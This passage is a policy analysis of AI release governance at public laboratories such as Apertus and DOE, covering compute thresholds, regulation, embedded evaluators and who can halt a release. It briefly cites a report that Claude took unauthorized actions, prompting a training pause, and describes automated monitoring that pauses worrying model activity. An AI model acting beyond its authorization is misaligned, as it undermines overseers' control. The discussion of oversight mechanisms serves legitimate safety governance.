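Chinese experts have endorsed the principle. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* is a report that Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the China-based World Internet Conference. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option to roll a system back or shut it down. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, so it depends more heavily on testing and thresholds. Of the 24 countries the report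 assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

### Apertus and DOE

The Swiss Apertus project has no document it calls a safety framework, but its release procedure partly serves as one, because a risk that is both likely and severe can block a release.

The published results show how the team applied this rule. When testers asked Apertus 1.5 questions that assumed harmful health advice was correct, it consistently warned them, except in Serbian. Xu and colleagues decided not to block the release, because the candidates still did better than other commonly used open-weight models. They used the same reasoning for false claims about private people. Comparing a model with its competitors is a reasonable way to judge a modest fault, but if other developers became careless about health advice, a worse Apertus could pass.

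| Part of a framework | Apertus 1.5 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | DOE's Genesis models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | A likely and severe risk blocks release | Yellow and red lines for each risk | None in the guides for model teams |
| Tests | Manual tests and benchmarks, with refusals removed for misuse | Evaluations of many developers' models | Security and scientific tests |
| Who decides | Safety lead recommends; final decision-maker unclear | Unclear | Classification officials for secrecy; unclear for misuse |
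| Public report | Technical report, with the full review on request | Risk reports | Model cards, where teams publish them |

DOE's guide for Genesis teams lists minimum tests, its model card has a safety entry, and the planned procedures for Genesis-Science-1 require people to approve what the model does. None of these sets a capability level at which a release must stop. DOE may have such a rule in an internal order or a contract, where it keeps much of its security policy.

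### Which laws reach a public laboratory

The EU's AI Act counts public authorities as providers of AI models. The Act applies to a Swiss or American model once anyone offers it on the EU market, even for free. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and work on any model before its release. A fusion surrogate that stays inside a laboratory fits the research exemption. Apertus probably doesn't, because its licence allows commercial use. The Act also excludes AI used only for military or national-security purposes, which would exempt NNSA's weapons models even if they reached Europe.

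The duties for general-purpose models come in two layers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This excludes weather models and probably genome models, even if a genome model is risky. Developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, unless they release the model as open source, write technical documentation.

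The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption no longer applies to it. The developer has to test the model adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to meet these duties through a safety framework. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026, including the power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

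California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers people, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so it doesn't apply to federal agencies. It might apply to the limited liability company that runs Argonne, although the US Constitution restricts how far a state can regulate work for the federal government. California can fine a developer under SB 53 but can't use the law to block a release.

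Federal rules on agencies' own AI mostly govern how agencies use it. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before relying on it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum would apply if DOE used a model to decide who gets a security clearance, but publishing a chemistry model for others to use involves no such decision by the department. The memorandum excludes national-security systems.

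In September 2026 the White House issued another executive order and an accord with industry on "super intelligence" (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, and its industry signatories are six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). No national laboratory signed on its own behalf.

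### Apertus 70B against the compute lines

The larger Apertus 1.0 model has 70 billion parameters, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus's training compute is 63% of the EU's threshold for serious-risk testing and about 6% of California's threshold. Apertus is well past the point where the EU treats a model as general-purpose, so the EU's basic duties probably apply, but the duties to test for serious risks do not.

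Version 1.5 started from the finished model and added about 2.2 trillion tokens, or another 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU counts cumulative training, which brings the total to roughly 7.2 × 10²⁴. An estimate from the project's throughput logs is slightly higher, because the rule of thumb ignores the extra work of processing long documents. Three more updates of that size would take the model to about 10²⁵, so the project could come under the EU's stricter duties without training a bigger model. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, it would need about 238 trillion tokens in total.

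The project has published a summary of its training data on the Commission's template and, voluntarily, a code-of-practice document on transparency and copyright. It says it does not claim that either document satisfies any legal obligation. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models above the systemic-risk threshold.

A very large model can also stay under the EU's threshold, because many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb includes only that fraction. Arcee's 400-billion-parameter model uses 13 billion at a time. If Genesis-Science-1 has a trillion parameters and uses the same proportion, about 33 billion, Arcee could train it on about 50 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. DOE's largest open language model could easily be subject to neither the EU's systemic-risk duties nor SB 53.

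### Embedded evaluators and public inspectors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

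For METR's review of the August risk report, outside technical experts had this kind of access and saw material that the public couldn't. They publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. METR was also allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could learn whether the information they couldn't check mattered to those findings.

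The weakness is that the company being examined grants the access. To change that, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators.

Overseers of the DOE laboratories already have legal powers of this kind. DOE's inspector general can demand documents from contractors. GAO audits the department for Congress. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects the laboratories' safety and security. Congressional committees can question officials and cut a programme's budget. In Switzerland, the Federal Audit Office can examine the federal institutes' spending, and parliament sets their funding.

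These bodies mostly check money, worker safety, and the protection of secrets. Their inspectors can cite a rule when they find an unlocked safe, but they may have none to cite when they find an untested chemistry model. It is unclear whether any of these bodies has ever examined a decision to publish a model, and most of their staff would need help to do it. METR's staff, by contrast, understand models but have no right to enter a national laboratory.

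Public overseers aren't fully independent either. President Trump dismissed DOE's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. If that centre tests a DOE model, its staff may be answering to an administration that has promised that model to the public.

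### Who could actually stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can stop a release within hours. The board can overrule or replace the chief executive. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. A government can sometimes intervene, as the administration did when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model.

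Some decisions to stop are now automated. After security incidents in 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). This guards against a model that misbehaves during training or testing, but not against people misusing a well-behaved model after its release.

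Companies have a financial incentive not to delay a release. A delay costs revenue and may let a competitor get ahead, and many employees own shares. Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution, because people choose employers partly for their safety practices and rivals then copy those practices. This effect is plausible for hiring, but it is much harder to say whether it outweighs the revenue from a major release. Axios reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping.

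Many people can stop a DOE laboratory from releasing a model, for reasons specific to their roles. A classification officer can stop a release over nuclear secrets, an export-control officer over a controlled technology, and a lawyer over a patent. The office funding the work can withdraw the money, and the Secretary of Energy can presumably stop any release. It is much less clear who would stop a model that breaks no rule but gives a novice real help with a chemical weapon.

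Scientists get credit for a model only when people use it. DOE grades its contractors every year, and the grade affects their fee, so they have reason to deliver what the department has announced. Leaking a secret can end a career or lead to prison, while misuse of a published model may never be traced to the laboratory. These incentives make staff extremely careful about secrets but do little to make them careful about capabilities that could be misused. The pressure to release is still weaker than a company's in one way, because a late release would not bankrupt a public laboratory.

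Apertus is between the two. It has no investors, and its safety lead's role is defined in writing. But the lead is part of the project that has an interest in releasing the model, and the project exists to show that public institutions can build one.

### The argument from lagging capability

Many people at public laboratories would say that they don't need a framework because their models are behind the best ones available. They would argue that somebody who wants help with an attack will use the best model, so publishing a weaker one adds almost nothing to the danger.

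The evidence for the lag is good, at least for general models. With its reasoning mode off, Apertus 1.5 70B solved 10% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the best commercial models solve nearly all of them. Its hacking ability was also well below that of common open-weight models, so a serious attacker in 2026 would have no reason to choose it for its capabilities.

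The laboratory should compare its model with the best open-weight model, because the best commercial model isn't always the right comparison. Someone might get more help from a weaker model that has had its refusals removed and that no one else can monitor or switch off. Apertus passes this comparison too, so the argument still holds for it.

The assumption that a laboratory's model lags behind others is wrong for models that lead in one field. Intern-S1 could be mediocre at general conversation and still be the best open model for planning a synthesis. Government laboratories build science models largely because they hope to do something that general models can't, so they can't assume that their models lag in every field.

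A lag also only postpones the problem. In May 2025, Anthropic thought its newest model might have reached the first weapons threshold. A public laboratory 18 months behind would reach the same point around the end of 2026. Defenders can answer that other open-weight models would have got there first, and they may be right. But they would then be arguing that someone else has already published something equally dangerous, and no longer that the model is weak.

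Every developer in a series can truthfully say that its model added almost nothing to the existing risk, but small increases accumulate. If ten developers in a row each release a model that is 2% more helpful to an attacker than the last, the final model is about 22% more helpful than the model that preceded all ten. Anthropic's policy sensibly requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the company relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, and the report must set out the comparison. A public laboratory could require approval from outside the model team whenever the case for release depends on what others have published.

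### Should public laboratories adopt a framework?

The best reason to adopt a framework is that publishing weights is permanent, so a laboratory that does it needs a rule written calmly in advance more than a company does. A framework would also name a decision-maker, which matters more at DOE than at a company because so many people share the responsibility. Neither the EU's stricter duties nor SB 53 is likely to cover most laboratory models, so it may be a long time before the law requires laboratories to have a framework.

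Apertus has a further reason to commit in advance, because its main defence against misuse is the model's limited capability. The project should decide what level of capability would be too high to release before it trains the model. If it waits, it will be deciding about a finished model with a release date already set.

The objections have some merit. A commercial framework needs staff for evaluations, monitoring and regular reports, and ModCon's safety group is small. Thresholds that companies wrote for chatbots make no sense for a model of plasma. A framework can also give false comfort, especially if the organization that wrote it changes it whenever it becomes inconvenient. DOE laboratories already follow classification and export laws, which they can't change.

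Most of this is a reason not to copy a company's framework, but much less of a reason not to have a short one. DOE could write a single framework for all 17 laboratories and exempt weather models and similar predictors in one line. For language, biological and chemistry models, the framework could name two or three capabilities that would stop open release, the test for each, and the official who decides. That official should not work for the model team or be responsible for meeting its release date. DOE could keep the sensitive thresholds classified and publish only whether a model passed.

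Public commitments also make failures easier to notice. In a review of its first year under the original policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. It could report these small lapses only because it had written down what it planned to do. If a DOE laboratory skipped a misuse test, an inspector would first have to establish whether the laboratory had committed to running it.
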